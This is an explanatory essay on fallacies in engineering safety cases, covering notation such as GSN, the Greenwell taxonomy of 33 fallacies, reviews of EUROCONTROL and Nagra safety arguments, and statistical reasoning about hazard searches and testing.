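# Fallacies in Safety Arguments: Catalogues and Evidence on Whether Reviewers Detect Them

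## What a safety argument is and how its reasoning can fail

A safety case is a documented argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, medical devices and oil platforms. The safety argument is the reasoning in the case that links the evidence to the claim of safety. This reasoning can be flawed even when every test result it relies on is correct. A fallacy is a recurring pattern of bad reasoning. Safety researchers have catalogued the fallacies they find in safety arguments, hoping that reviewers who know the patterns will catch more of them.

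Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the use of safety cases to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases belong to a wider class, assurance cases, which may argue for security, reliability or some other property. Researchers now propose safety cases for artificial intelligence too, as in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026). But Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found little empirical evidence of their benefits.

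### Who writes the case, who reviews it and what the review decides

In the British nuclear industry, the organisation with the legal duty for safety writes the safety case. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), calls this organisation the dutyholder, and ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, sets out what the case should contain. The case should describe the plant as it really is, analyse the faults and hazards with their likelihoods and consequences, and state the safety claims with the arguments and evidence for them. It should also give the limits within which staff must operate the plant and identify any weaknesses in the design or the case itself. ONR wants the people who will use the case to help prepare it, since they know how the plant runs day to day.

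Authors should look for flaws in their own safety argument as they build it. Independent reviewers then examine it. Hawkins counts reviewers as independent if they took no active part in developing the case, whether they are colleagues from elsewhere in the same organisation or outsiders such as auditors, regulators and customers. These reviewers may know of contrary evidence that the authors have not seen, and they are better placed to notice unstated assumptions.

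Permission to proceed depends on the review. In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before they can be certified and approved. ONR also expects an adequate case before a project enters each new stage. Before construction begins, for example, there must be good reason to believe that the building will perform its safety function and that the layout does not rule out safe operation.

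A bad safety case can pass through all of this. Charles Haddon-Cave, who reported on the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan in 2006, concluded that its safety case "missed the key dangers" and that proper skill, care and attention in preparing it would have saved the aircraft. Critics of safety cases, the best known being Nancy Leveson, see confirmation bias as a persistent cause of such failures, because an author asked to show that a system is safe starts with that conclusion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

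### A small safety argument

Most safety arguments contain something like the following reasoning, however long the document around it:

1. All hazards were identified.
2. Each identified hazard is controlled.
3. Therefore the system is acceptably safe.

Hawkins works through a version of it for an imaginary insulin pump. The development team keeps a hazard log, a list of the ways the pump could hurt someone. Its three entries are low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

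Many engineers would draw this argument as a diagram. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York first developed in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the symbols. The table applies them to the pump. The assumption comes from SCSC's example, and the piece of evidence was added for illustration.

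| GSN element | Shape | Text for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (the main claim) | Rectangle | The infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use |
| Strategy (how the claim divides) | Parallelogram | Argument over the risks of the identified hazards |
| Context (what the terms refer to) | Rounded box | "Identified hazards" means those in the hazard log |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | All credible hazards have been identified |
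| Goals (supporting claims) | Rectangles | The risk of low blood sugar is adequately addressed; likewise for high blood sugar and for infection |
| Solution (a pointer to evidence) | Circle | Failure analysis for low blood sugar |

Solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run sideways to context and assumptions. The row of supporting goals represents premise 2 of the prose argument, and the assumption represents premise 1.

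The main alternative is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation from the safety firm Adelard that needs fewer symbols. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach taken to support the claim, and evidence as a reference to a report or other document. The pump argument would look much the same in either notation, with "claim" for goal, "argument" for strategy and "evidence" for solution. A tidy diagram does not show that the reasoning is good. SCSC states explicitly that GSN documents an argument that somebody asserts and does not establish that it is true.

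### Why the argument cannot be a proof

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates must be mortal, whatever we learn later. In an inductive argument, true premises only make the conclusion likely, and new evidence may still show it to be false.

The pump team can vouch that it searched competently for hazards, but not that it found them all. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* therefore states the first premise of the hazard argument as "hazard identification was done adequately", and the second as the claim that all identified hazards are acceptably managed. The conclusion is that all hazards are acceptably managed. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because an adequate search can miss a hazard. In Hawkins's example, the log contains three hazards, and a report from earlier pumps reveals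 a fourth, which is that patients may have an allergic reaction to the materials.

Rewording the first premise as "all hazards have been identified" makes the argument deductive, provided that "adequately safe" means, as it does for Hawkins's pump, that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. If every hazard is in the log, and the risk from every hazard in the log is that low, then the pump must be adequately safe.

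But the new premise also needs support, and the only support available is still that competent people searched carefully and found nothing more. The step from "we searched well" to "there is nothing else to find" is as uncertain as before, but it now supports the first premise instead of the conclusion. The allergy report therefore refutes a premise, where under the first wording it refuted the conclusion and left both premises standing, but this makes no difference to the patient with the allergy.

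In GSN, authors can handle this uncertainty in two ways. They can record the premise as an assumption, which SCSC defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. This is honest but gives the premise no support. Or they can argue separately that the log is complete, as Hawkins does, based on the rigour of the search, the experience of the people who did it and the review of the result. Each of these points makes a missing hazard less likely but doesn't rule one out, so Hawkins adds a procedure for users to report new hazards once the pump is in service. A reviewer who rejected every argument short of proof would reject every safety case, so it is more useful to ask whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion.

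### False evidence, missing evidence and faulty steps

An argument of this kind can let its reader down in several ways, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes the evidence in a safety argument is false. For example, the argument may include the claim that the team has closed every entry in the hazard log when one is still open. A reviewer can't find this error by checking the logic and has to open the log, which is why SCSC lists auditing the evidence as a separate job from criticising the argument.

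Sometimes part of the evidence is missing. For example, the claim may be that the pump is safe against all three hazards in the log, while the argument includes analyses of only two. Those analyses may be excellent, but they don't show that the pump is safe against the third hazard.

In a faulty step, the evidence exists and is true but does not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose an author cites a test report on the previous version of a pump's software to show that the current version limits the dose correctly. The report is accurate, but the software has changed since, and nobody has explained why the old results still apply. A reviewer who checked only that the report exists and contains no errors would accept the step.

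The distinction between missing evidence and a faulty step is less clear than it looks in these examples. Evidence that the new version did not change the dose limit would repair the argument about the software, so its flaw could equally be called missing evidence. The main catalogue for safety arguments, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, includes the omission of key evidence among its 33 fallacies. A wrong number in a test report, however, is a factual error, not a fallacy.

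### Formal and informal fallacies

A formal fallacy is a fault visible in the form of an argument alone, whatever its words mean. Graydon offers a simple test: replace the terms with meaningless symbols and see whether the fault is still there. Take this argument:

If the pump is safe, it will pass its release tests. It passed its release tests. Therefore it is safe.

This argument has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A", which logicians call affirming the consequent. The form is invalid whatever A and B stand for, because B may be true for some other reason. For example, a pump whose seal fails after a year will also pass its release tests. Passing is some evidence of safety, and an author could use it that way in an inductive argument, but it is a mistake to claim that safety must follow from it.

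A reader can detect an informal fallacy only by considering the argument's claims about the world. The hazard argument is prone to one such fallacy, arguing from ignorance, which is treating a lack of evidence against a claim as support for it. Greenwell and colleagues illustrate it with an author who asserts that all credible hazards have been identified because no evidence exists of any others. The author mentions no attempt to find such evidence, and if nobody looked for it, its absence does not support the claim.

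Writing an argument in symbols will not expose this fault, because good arguments can have the same form. Graydon gives the example of a householder who looks inside her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is no car. She too argues from a lack of contrary evidence, and she is right to, because one look is enough to check a garage. Finding all the ways in which a pump might injure a patient takes a much wider search. To tell the good argument from the bad one, a reviewer has to know how thoroughly people searched and how likely such a search was to find something, which takes knowledge of pumps as well as logic.

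### A bad argument for a true conclusion

If the pump's safety case does rely on an argument from ignorance but the log happens to be complete, the conclusion is true even though the reasoning is worthless. A reviewer who finds such a fallacy learns that one piece of support for the safety claim has gone, but learns very little about the pump. Greenwell and colleagues make the same distinction, as they set out to examine the form of safety arguments and not to evaluate the safety of the systems.

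Hawkins distinguishes rebuttals from undercutting objections. A rebuttal gives a reason to think the claim is false, as the allergy report does for the claim that the log is complete. An undercutting objection attacks the link between the support and the claim, as when a reviewer points out that nobody searched properly. Both are reasons for doubt, which other writers on safety cases call "defeaters". Only a rebuttal is evidence of an actual hazard. Concluding that the pump is dangerous because the argument for its safety is bad would also be an argument from ignorance.

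The finding still damages the authors' case, because the dutyholder has to demonstrate safety and a regulator can withhold permission without demonstrating danger. If a necessary step fails, the demonstration is incomplete until the authors repair the step, support the claim another way or change the design. A fallacy that everybody misses also does harm, because people will then trust the system more than the evidence warrants.

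### Three terms for measuring reviewers

It is hard to measure how often reviewers miss fallacies in a real safety case, because nobody has a complete list of its faults and so nobody can say what share of them a reviewer found. One way around this is to run an experiment using a document with faults added on purpose. These faults are called planted flaws, and the experimenter knows where all of them are.

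A reviewer's detection rate is the share of known flaws that the reviewer reports. For example, if a pump safety case has ten planted flaws and a reviewer reports nine problems, six of which match planted flaws, the detection rate is six out of ten, or 60%.

The other three reports need checking before anyone marks them as mistakes. One may describe a real fault in the original document that the experimenter overlooked. If the reasoning flagged in the other two is sound, they are false alarms. Experienced readers also raise false alarms. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, one of the two reviewers marked a passage in a Swiss safety case for a radioactive waste store as arguing from ignorance, but both later agreed that the reasoning was not fallacious.

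A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. A reviewer who marked every step in the document as faulty would find all ten planted flaws without showing which steps need repair.

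## What two reviewers found in three published safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) based their catalogue of fallacies partly on a reading of safety cases from industry. They read these cases because their earlier studies of failed systems had led them to suspect that fallacies were common in safety arguments generally. One of those systems was a low-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident.

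### How they chose and read the cases

The team found eight publicly available safety arguments, covering air traffic, cars, commuter rail, electrical engineering, nuclear engineering and radioactive waste. They picked three that were organised so that people without expert knowledge of the field could read them. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates air traffic management in Europe. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering the airspace of all member states. Nagra, the Swiss cooperative responsible for disposing of radioactive waste, wrote the third to show that it could safely bury waste in a rock formation called Opalinus Clay.

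Two of the four authors read each case independently. Both knew at least the basics of fallacies from the philosophical literature. Each reviewer highlighted any reasoning he thought faulty and wrote a short note on what was wrong with it. The two then discussed their notes until they agreed which ones marked real fallacies. They took the names of the fallacies from a general textbook, T. Edward Damer's *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*, because they had not yet compiled their own catalogue.

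| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Upheld | Reported by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| All three | | 28 | 26 | 45 | 8 |

The bottom row and the last column are calculated from the published tallies. The "upheld" column counts a fault once even if both reviewers reported it, so the reviewers had four faults in common in the vertical separation case (15 + 18 − 29). This assumes that they withdrew only one comment across the three cases, the one in the Opalinus Clay case that Greenwell and colleagues mention.

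### Vertical separation and the training of flight crews

EUROCONTROL wrote the vertical separation case mainly in prose but repeated the argument as a GSN diagram in an appendix. To keep the work manageable, the reviewers read only the diagram.

| Type of fault | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons (the support has no bearing on the claim) | 5 | 15 | 16 |
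| Drawing the wrong conclusion (the support points to some other claim) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Red herring (irrelevant material distracts from a weak point) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fallacious use of language (the wording is ambiguous or misleading) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hasty generalisation (there is too little evidence) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The example Greenwell and colleagues print is about training flight crews for the new rules. The claim is that there is enough direct evidence that the training design is valid, and four premises support it. Three of them are statements that somebody has specified various aspects of the training programme. Only the fourth concerns whether the design is valid.

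A course specification records what the course contains, but the design is valid only if the course prepares crews for what they will meet in the air. If the course taught an outdated procedure for reporting a faulty altimeter, the specification would record that procedure accurately and all three premises would still be true. To support the claim, the authors would need evidence such as a comparison of the course with the tasks crews must perform, or results from crews who had taken it.

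This fault is easy to miss because the premises and the claim are all about training, and the claim has four premises under it where one might expect two or three. If the three irrelevant premises are removed, the fourth still supports the claim, but the reviewer has to ask whether it is enough by itself. The other three made that question easier to overlook.

In the vertical separation case, 15 of the 16 upheld instances of using the wrong reasons concerned a single repeated inference. Reviewer B marked it every time. Reviewer A marked the first few instances and then chose to ignore the rest.

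That choice accounts for B's slightly higher total. If the repeated inference counts as one fault, and every other entry in the table is a separate fault, the 29 faults become 15. A reported 12 of these, three times as many as B's four, and the repeated inference is the only one both reported. Repairing the case requires a list of every instance, but counting the inference once is probably a better way to measure how perceptive a reviewer is.

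Greenwell and colleagues note that A also reported a wider variety of faults, and suggest this may be because A had more background in logic and argumentation. That is possible, but with only one reviewer of each kind, we can't separate the effect of A's training from that of A's patience or interests.

Each reviewer marked two passages in the vertical separation case as ambiguous or misleading, but they marked different passages. Greenwell and colleagues infer from this that the two had trouble agreeing on which language was ambiguous. Yet the reviewers kept all four passages after discussing them, so each evidently accepted the other's examples once he saw them. The trouble seems to have been noticing the ambiguity, which is understandable, since a reader who has settled on one meaning of a phrase has no particular reason to look for another.

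### Whole airspace and the handovers between regions

The whole-airspace study was an early exploration of how EUROCONTROL might argue that European airspace would stay as safe under one unified air traffic organisation as it was under the existing separate ones. The reviewers read the two pages containing its main GSN diagrams, which presented two alternative arguments for the top claim that the airspace is safe. One divided the airspace into geographic areas, and the other was based on the rules for managing traffic across the whole airspace.

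Neither argument dealt with the boundaries between areas, where one controller hands an aircraft crossing Europe over to the next. Even if the controllers on each side of a boundary keep all their own aircraft safely apart, two aircraft on opposite sides may be converging while each controller watches only one of them. The airspace as a whole can therefore be unsafe when every area, considered alone, is safe.

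This is the fallacy of composition, the inference that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. The inference is sometimes sound. For example, if each of a device's five components weighs less than a kilogram, the device weighs less than five kilograms. It fails when the property also depends on how the parts interact, as the separation of aircraft does. To repair the argument, its authors would have to add a claim that handovers between areas are safe, a similar claim about traffic entering from airspace outside the system, and evidence for both.

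Both reviewers marked both arguments as faulty on this ground, the only type of fault in the study on which they agreed completely. They also agreed more closely on language here than in the vertical separation case, since the tallies imply that B's six marked passages included both of A's. A alone reported four red herrings and two omissions of key evidence.

### Opalinus Clay and the word "conservative"

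Nagra claimed that the clay is stable enough for a repository to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. Both reviewers found this case the most compelling of the three. B found nothing wrong with it. A marked three passages, including one as an argument from ignorance, but the two reviewers later agreed that this one was sound.

One weak point was Nagra's statement that it had treated uncertainties in the risk assessment with "a pessimistic or conservative approach". According to Greenwell and colleagues, the case offered no evidence for this. An assumption is conservative if it makes the calculated danger larger than the real danger is likely to be. For example, an analyst who doesn't know how long a waste canister will last might assume that it leaks early. If the calculated dose is still acceptable, the real one should be too. But this works only if each assumption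 errs in the safe direction, and when several processes interact, it isn't always obvious which direction that is. Readers need to see the assumptions and the reasons for thinking them pessimistic.

They also noted that Nagra had used a panel of experts to decide which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but the case did not mention any scenarios that the panel had rejected, or its reasons, so a reader could not judge whether the panel had left out something important. Nagra had also assumed that anyone who disturbed the repository in future would have present-day technology or something moderately more advanced. An unforeseen invention could make the analysis irrelevant, but Greenwell and colleagues admitted that they could hardly imagine how anyone would avoid this assumption over such a period.

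The complaint about conservatism depends on how much of the case one reads. The full *Project Opalinus Clay Safety Report* (Johnson, Schneider and colleagues, 2002) has nine chapters, and its summaries and contents pages alone fill more than 50 pages. It analyses a wide range of cases, including "what if?" cases that lie outside anything the scientific evidence supports, and the calculated doses are below the Swiss regulatory limit in every one. A companion volume on the calculations, Nagra's *Technical Report NTB 02-06*, refers readers to the safety report and its supporting documents for the justification of the assumptions. So the evidence that A found missing from the 22 pages may well exist elsewhere. If so, the argument needed a pointer to the evidence, which is a much smaller repair than producing it.

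Specialists who read the longer documents were largely satisfied. At the request of the Swiss Federal Office of Energy, nine of them spent about seven months on the case, put written questions to Nagra, met its staff twice and toured an underground laboratory in the clay. They concluded in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety of Disposal of Spent Fuel, HLW and Long-lived ILW in Switzerland* (2004) that Nagra had chosen its assessment cases well and had argued convincingly that some remaining uncertainty was highly unlikely to compromise safety. But they also noted that the choice of "what if?" cases was subjective and somewhat arbitrary, as Nagra itself acknowledged, and asked for clearer criteria in future. This resembles the complaint about the expert panel, although it concerns a different set of cases, because both the specialists and the readers with little knowledge of geology wanted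 to know how Nagra had decided what to analyse.

### A flaw that took knowledge of aviation to find

The safety researcher Ladkin (2002) also criticised the vertical separation case, four years before the review by Greenwell and colleagues. The plan was to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. In *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03*, Ladkin argued that EUROCONTROL had shown at most that this would be safe for aircraft without automatic collision-avoidance equipment, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Most aircraft in the airspace had to carry this equipment.

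EUROCONTROL had left the equipment out of its main calculation, arguing that the equipment only ever reduces the risk of collision, so airspace that meets the safety target without it must also meet the target with it. Ladkin considered two ways of reading this argument.

On one reading, the premise is that the equipment doesn't increase the risk in any situation. It then follows that the equipment doesn't increase the risk overall. But a single counterexample refutes the premise, and Ladkin thought he had several, including an incident over Switzerland in 2000 and the mid-air collision over Lake Constance in 2002.

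The other reading is that the equipment may increase the risk in some situations but reduces it overall. This could be true even if Ladkin was right about the incidents, but somebody would have to do the sum. Write R(i) for the risk with the equipment in situation i, and P(i) for how often that situation occurs. EUROCONTROL would then need to show that

Σ R(i) × P(i) < the target level of risk.

Made-up numbers show why the sum matters. Suppose the risk without the equipment is 10 units in every encounter, and the equipment cuts it to 2 in 99 of every 100 encounters. If the risk in the remaining encounter rises to 500, the average with the equipment is about 7, which is an improvement. If it rises to 1,000, the average is about 12, and the airspace would be safer without the equipment. Ladkin could not find this calculation in the safety case.

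EUROCONTROL disagreed. In *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, Ladkin describes a November 2002 meeting in Brussels where its managers told him that he had misunderstood the argument and that one of their projects had done the calculation. He read the project's reports and found a simulation that was based on a couple of days of radar data and had produced no worrying incidents, but no calculation of the kind he had asked for. He also doubted that such data could ever settle the matter, because the target was one collision in 200 to 400 million flight hours, and he estimated that European traffic would take 10 to 20 years to accumulate that many. Ladkin claimed only that the case had not established that the new separation was safe, not that it was unsafe. This is his account, and EUROCONTROL might have told it differently.

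Greenwell and colleagues do not mention collision-avoidance equipment in their discussion of the case, but they do not describe each of the 29 faults. It would not be surprising if their reviewers had missed this one, because they read the diagram in the appendix, while Ladkin took his objections largely from the prose. On the first reading, the argument also contains no bad step. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know or suspect that equipment designed to prevent collisions can sometimes contribute to one.

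### How much weight the counts can bear

Greenwell and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis was right and that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments. Three cases are weak evidence for this. The team did not choose them at random, and choosing the readable ones could have biased the result in either direction, since a clear layout may go with clear thinking or may make bad thinking easier to see. The results also varied widely, from two faults in 22 pages to 14 faults in two pages. The reviewers read both of the high-count cases as diagrams, so it is hard to tell whether Nagra reasoned better than EUROCONTROL or whether GSN made weak steps easier to see by giving every claim its own box.

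Both EUROCONTROL documents were preliminary, but the reviewers thought them worth examining because people writing later arguments would probably build on them and could remove the faults first. That is reasonable for the whole-airspace study. But the vertical separation case had already served its purpose by 2006, since aircraft were flying under the new rules when Ladkin visited Brussels in 2002. EUROCONTROL also developed a post-implementation safety case, according to a conference paper from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The reviewers found the 29 faults in the earlier, preliminary case.

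A more basic problem is that nobody had an independent list of the faults in these documents. The two reviewers who raised the comments also decided which to uphold, and they had started out expecting fallacies to be common. Confirmation bias can affect reviewers looking for faults as well as authors defending a design. The reviewers withdrew one of their 46 comments, and an outside judge might have withdrawn more. Reviewer A reported 27 of the 45 upheld faults and Reviewer B reported 26, or roughly 60% each, but these are not detection rates because the list omits any faults both reviewers missed.

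The tallies also don't weight faults by how much they matter. The reviewers judged only the form of the arguments, so an ambiguous phrase counts as much as the missing argument about handovers. EUROCONTROL could fix the phrase by rewriting a sentence, but to fill the gap it would have to find out whether handovers are safe.

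## The catalogue of 33 fallacies and how to apply it

General logic textbooks list dozens of fallacies, but many of them, such as threatening the listener, are unlikely to appear in a safety case. Greenwell and colleagues wanted a shorter list that engineers with no training in logic could use and that reviewers could apply without first learning every entry.

### From 339 entries to 33

The team started from five general catalogues, by Damer (60 fallacies), Gary Curtis (65), Bradley Dowden (107), Madsen Pirie (75) and Trudy Govier (32). These contain 339 entries in total, counting a fallacy once for each catalogue it appears in. The table tallies what the team did with them.

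| Type of entry | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional appeals, left out | 25 | Scare tactic, argument from outrage |
| Malicious fallacies, left out | 47 | Personal attack, straw man |
| Formal fallacies, left out | 48 | Affirming the consequent |
| Causal fallacies, left out | 12 | Reversing cause and effect |
| Others, left out one by one | 69 | Wishful thinking, hasty generalisation |
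| Near-duplicates, merged | 34 | |
| Kept | 104 | |

Many of the 104 remaining entries were the same fallacy listed in different catalogues, and merging the duplicates left 33. The team took this overlap as a sign that philosophers agree on which fallacies typically appear in arguments. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because textbook writers read one another and none of the five was writing about safety cases. Dowden's list, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, has since grown to 231 names and now includes a warning that researchers disagree about how to classify fallacies.

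### What the exclusions cost

The team left out formal fallacies because anyone can write a purely deductive argument in symbols and have a machine check it. But most safety arguments are in prose or diagrams, so there is usually nothing for a machine to check. The omission still matters fairly little in practice, because an author who affirms the consequent, by saying that a pump must be safe because it passed its release tests, can weaken the claim to say that the result makes safety more likely. The question is then how much more likely, which the catalogue covers elsewhere.

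The case for leaving out causal fallacies is weaker. Greenwell and colleagues thought safety arguments rarely try to show that one event causes another, except by inferring a cause from a correlation, for which they kept an entry. Yet engineers often estimate the probability of a hazard from a fault tree, a diagram that traces the hazard back to the failures that could produce it. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, advise reviewers to ask whether the tree represents the causes accurately and whether the root causes are independent. Suppose a pump has two alarms, each of which fails once in a thousand uses. If the failures are independent, both alarms will fail together once in a million uses, but if one loose power cable causes nearly all the failures of both, they will fail together almost once in a thousand.

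The team dropped malicious fallacies because it assumed that people who write safety cases do not set out to deceive. But an engineer can commit some of these fallacies innocently. For example, an engineer who misunderstands a reviewer's objection may answer a straw man, a distorted version of the objection that is easier to attack. The team also dropped fallacies of refutation because safety cases seldom contain refutations. This may be less true of British defence projects, because Defence Standard 00-56, which Yuan and Kelly quote, calls for people to keep trying to refute the evidence and arguments, and to record in the safety case how they dealt with any counter-evidence.

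Wishful thinking means treating a claim as true because one wants it to be true. The team left it out of the catalogue because an author is very unlikely to do this explicitly. But an author facing a launch deadline may stop looking for hazards too soon or leave out an unfavourable test result. Reviewers can't see this kind of confirmation bias as a premise in the text, so it makes sense to catalogue the resulting omission instead. It would still be useful to know which results the author had a reason to want.

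The team dropped hasty generalisation, which means offering too little evidence for a claim, because its definition is so broad that it includes most of the other fallacies. This decision is harder to reconcile with the team's own reading of safety cases, since Reviewer A had marked four instances in the vertical separation case. The objection is still reasonable, because a label that only means "too little evidence" doesn't show an author what to add. Narrower entries, such as insufficient sample size, cover much of what was dropped.

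The team also dropped "drawing the wrong conclusion" without giving a reason, although A had found three instances of it. A reviewer could classify these as "irrelevant premise", but that label suggests deleting the evidence, when it might be better to keep it and change the conclusion to one it supports. Seven of the 45 faults that the reviewers upheld were therefore of types missing from their own catalogue.

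### The eight groups

| Group | What goes wrong | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The author assumes the claim, or defines a term so that the claim is trivially true | Circular argument; circular definition |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material may distract the reader from a weak claim | Irrelevant premise; verbose argument |
| Fallacious appeals | The author offers an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison as evidence | Appeals to common practice, to improper or anonymous authority, to money and to novelty; association fallacy; genetic fallacy |
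| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses probability or statistics | Faith in probability; gambler's fallacy; insufficient sample size; pseudo-precision; unrepresentative sample |
| Unsupported assertions | The author gives no evidence for a claim | Arguing from ignorance; unjustified comparison; unjustified distinction |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances, and the author does not show that it holds in general | False dichotomy; damning the alternatives; correlation implies causation; destroying the rule; destroying the exception |
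| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something it needs | Omission of key evidence; fallacious composition; fallacious division; ignoring available counter-evidence; oversimplification |
| Linguistic fallacies | Misleading wording leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion | Ambiguity; equivocation; suppressed quantification; vacuous explanation; vagueness |

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) illustrates **circular reasoning** with the claim that a system is safe because it meets a standard, and meets the standard because it is safe. The circle is easy to see when the two statements are side by side, but in a real case they may be many pages apart and worded differently. The reviewer should ask whether someone who doubted the conclusion could still accept the premise. To repair the argument,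 the author needs independent support for one of the statements, such as an outside laboratory's measurements showing that the system meets the standard.

**Diversionary arguments.** A safety case might support the claim that a pump's alarm is loud enough for a busy ward with ten pages on how the company chose the loudspeaker and one line giving the volume. The reviewer should ask whether the claim would be any weaker without the ten pages. If not, the author should delete them and then check whether the one line is enough. Safety cases can be very long, and the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately called a very long discussion "one of the most effective veils of Fallacy" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

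**Fallacious appeals.** According to Yuan and colleagues, the authorities in safety arguments may be people, committees, standards, "best practices" or a system's pedigree. The usual mistake is to rely on an authority outside its own field. An invented example is the claim that a pump's software is safe because the pump meets an electrical insulation standard. The reviewer should ask whether the authority's competence covers the claim, whether other experts agree and what evidence the opinion rests on. To fix the argument, its author can cite a suitable authority or give the evidence directly. Most appeals to authority are sound, so reviewers should not object just because an argument cites an expert.

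**Linguistic fallacies.** Yuan and colleagues describe authors who use "safety", "reliability" and "dependability" interchangeably, although the terms have different meanings. For example, a pump that delivers the same wrong dose every time is reliable but unsafe. The reviewer should replace each use of the word with its definition and check whether each step of the argument still works. If the evidence is about reliability and the claim is about safety, agreeing on a definition will expose the gap, but the author will need more evidence to close it. Leaving out "all" or "some" also creates ambiguity. "Pumps passed the drop test" could refer to every pump or only the two that were tested.

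### Unsupported assertions and the value of a search

The simplest fallacy in the catalogue is a claim without evidence. For example, a safety case might claim that "nurses will notice the warning light" but include no trial with nurses. The reviewer asks for evidence, and the author supplies it, narrows the claim or explicitly labels it an assumption.

Arguing from ignorance is harder to judge, because a lack of contrary evidence can support a claim if people have looked for that evidence. Greenwell and colleagues accept such an argument when the author cites a sufficiently exhaustive search. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people must have been able to discover the evidence if it existed. For example, a month of careful observation would not reveal that a seal fails after a year.

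*The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises people who list the possibilities they can think of, dismiss each one and treat the list as complete. One example is a group of forecasters who estimated the chance of an AI killing everyone by considering the main ways it might do so. A reader objected that a limited search which finds nothing is still evidence, and asked how a Bayesian, who updates probabilities as evidence arrives, should treat it.

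The answer depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hazard is missing from the log, and let d be the probability that the search would find such a hazard if there was one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a hazard is missing becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Suppose p is 50%. If a search that would find nine out of ten missing hazards finds nothing, p falls to about 9%. If the search would find only two out of ten, p falls only to 44%, which is hardly worth the effort. The critic is therefore right that any real search counts for something, but the post can also be right, because a list of whatever came to mind may count for very little.

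A reviewer will rarely know d, but can ask for evidence about it. One way to get it is to apply the same search method to an older pump whose hazards are known from years of use, and count how many it finds. Without such evidence, the author could at least name the search method, say who carried out the search, and explain why the method suits these hazards.

An extreme form of arguing from ignorance skips the search for evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as the argument that a situation will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out.

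The two remaining entries in the group are unjustified comparison and unjustified distinction. An author makes an unjustified comparison by saying that a new system is like an old safe one without addressing the differences. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such an argument may have contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. They give the basic argument as "X is like Y; Y is safe; so X is safe", and show that it becomes more convincing with the added premise that the differences between X and Y are minor. That premise also needs evidence, and providing it often takes the most effort. An unjustified distinction is the opposite mistake, such as dismissing an accident to a similar pump because that pump had a different name.

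### Generalising too far

An author who concludes "it works" from "it worked when we tried it" may have tried too few cases, tried the wrong kind of case, or forgotten the exceptions. The catalogue splits these three mistakes between its mathematical and anecdotal groups.

Yuan and Kelly describe an insulin pump that passes 400 tests without exceeding its maximum dose. The writer of the pump's safety argument concludes that it never will. If each test has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others, the probability of passing all 400 is (1 − p)^400. When p is 0.75%, this is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 400 passed tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about one dose in 130. At ten doses a day, that is about one overdose every two weeks.

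The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of the doses that patients will receive, which may understate the strength of the evidence. Engineers usually choose tests to reach the limits of the permitted range or to run every branch of the program, and 400 such tests can reveal more than 400 random ones. But the author then has to argue from what the tests covered, not how many there were. The reviewer should ask how high the failure rate could be without anyone noticing, and whether that would be acceptable. If it wouldn't, the author needs more tests, a different kind of evidence or a weaker claim.

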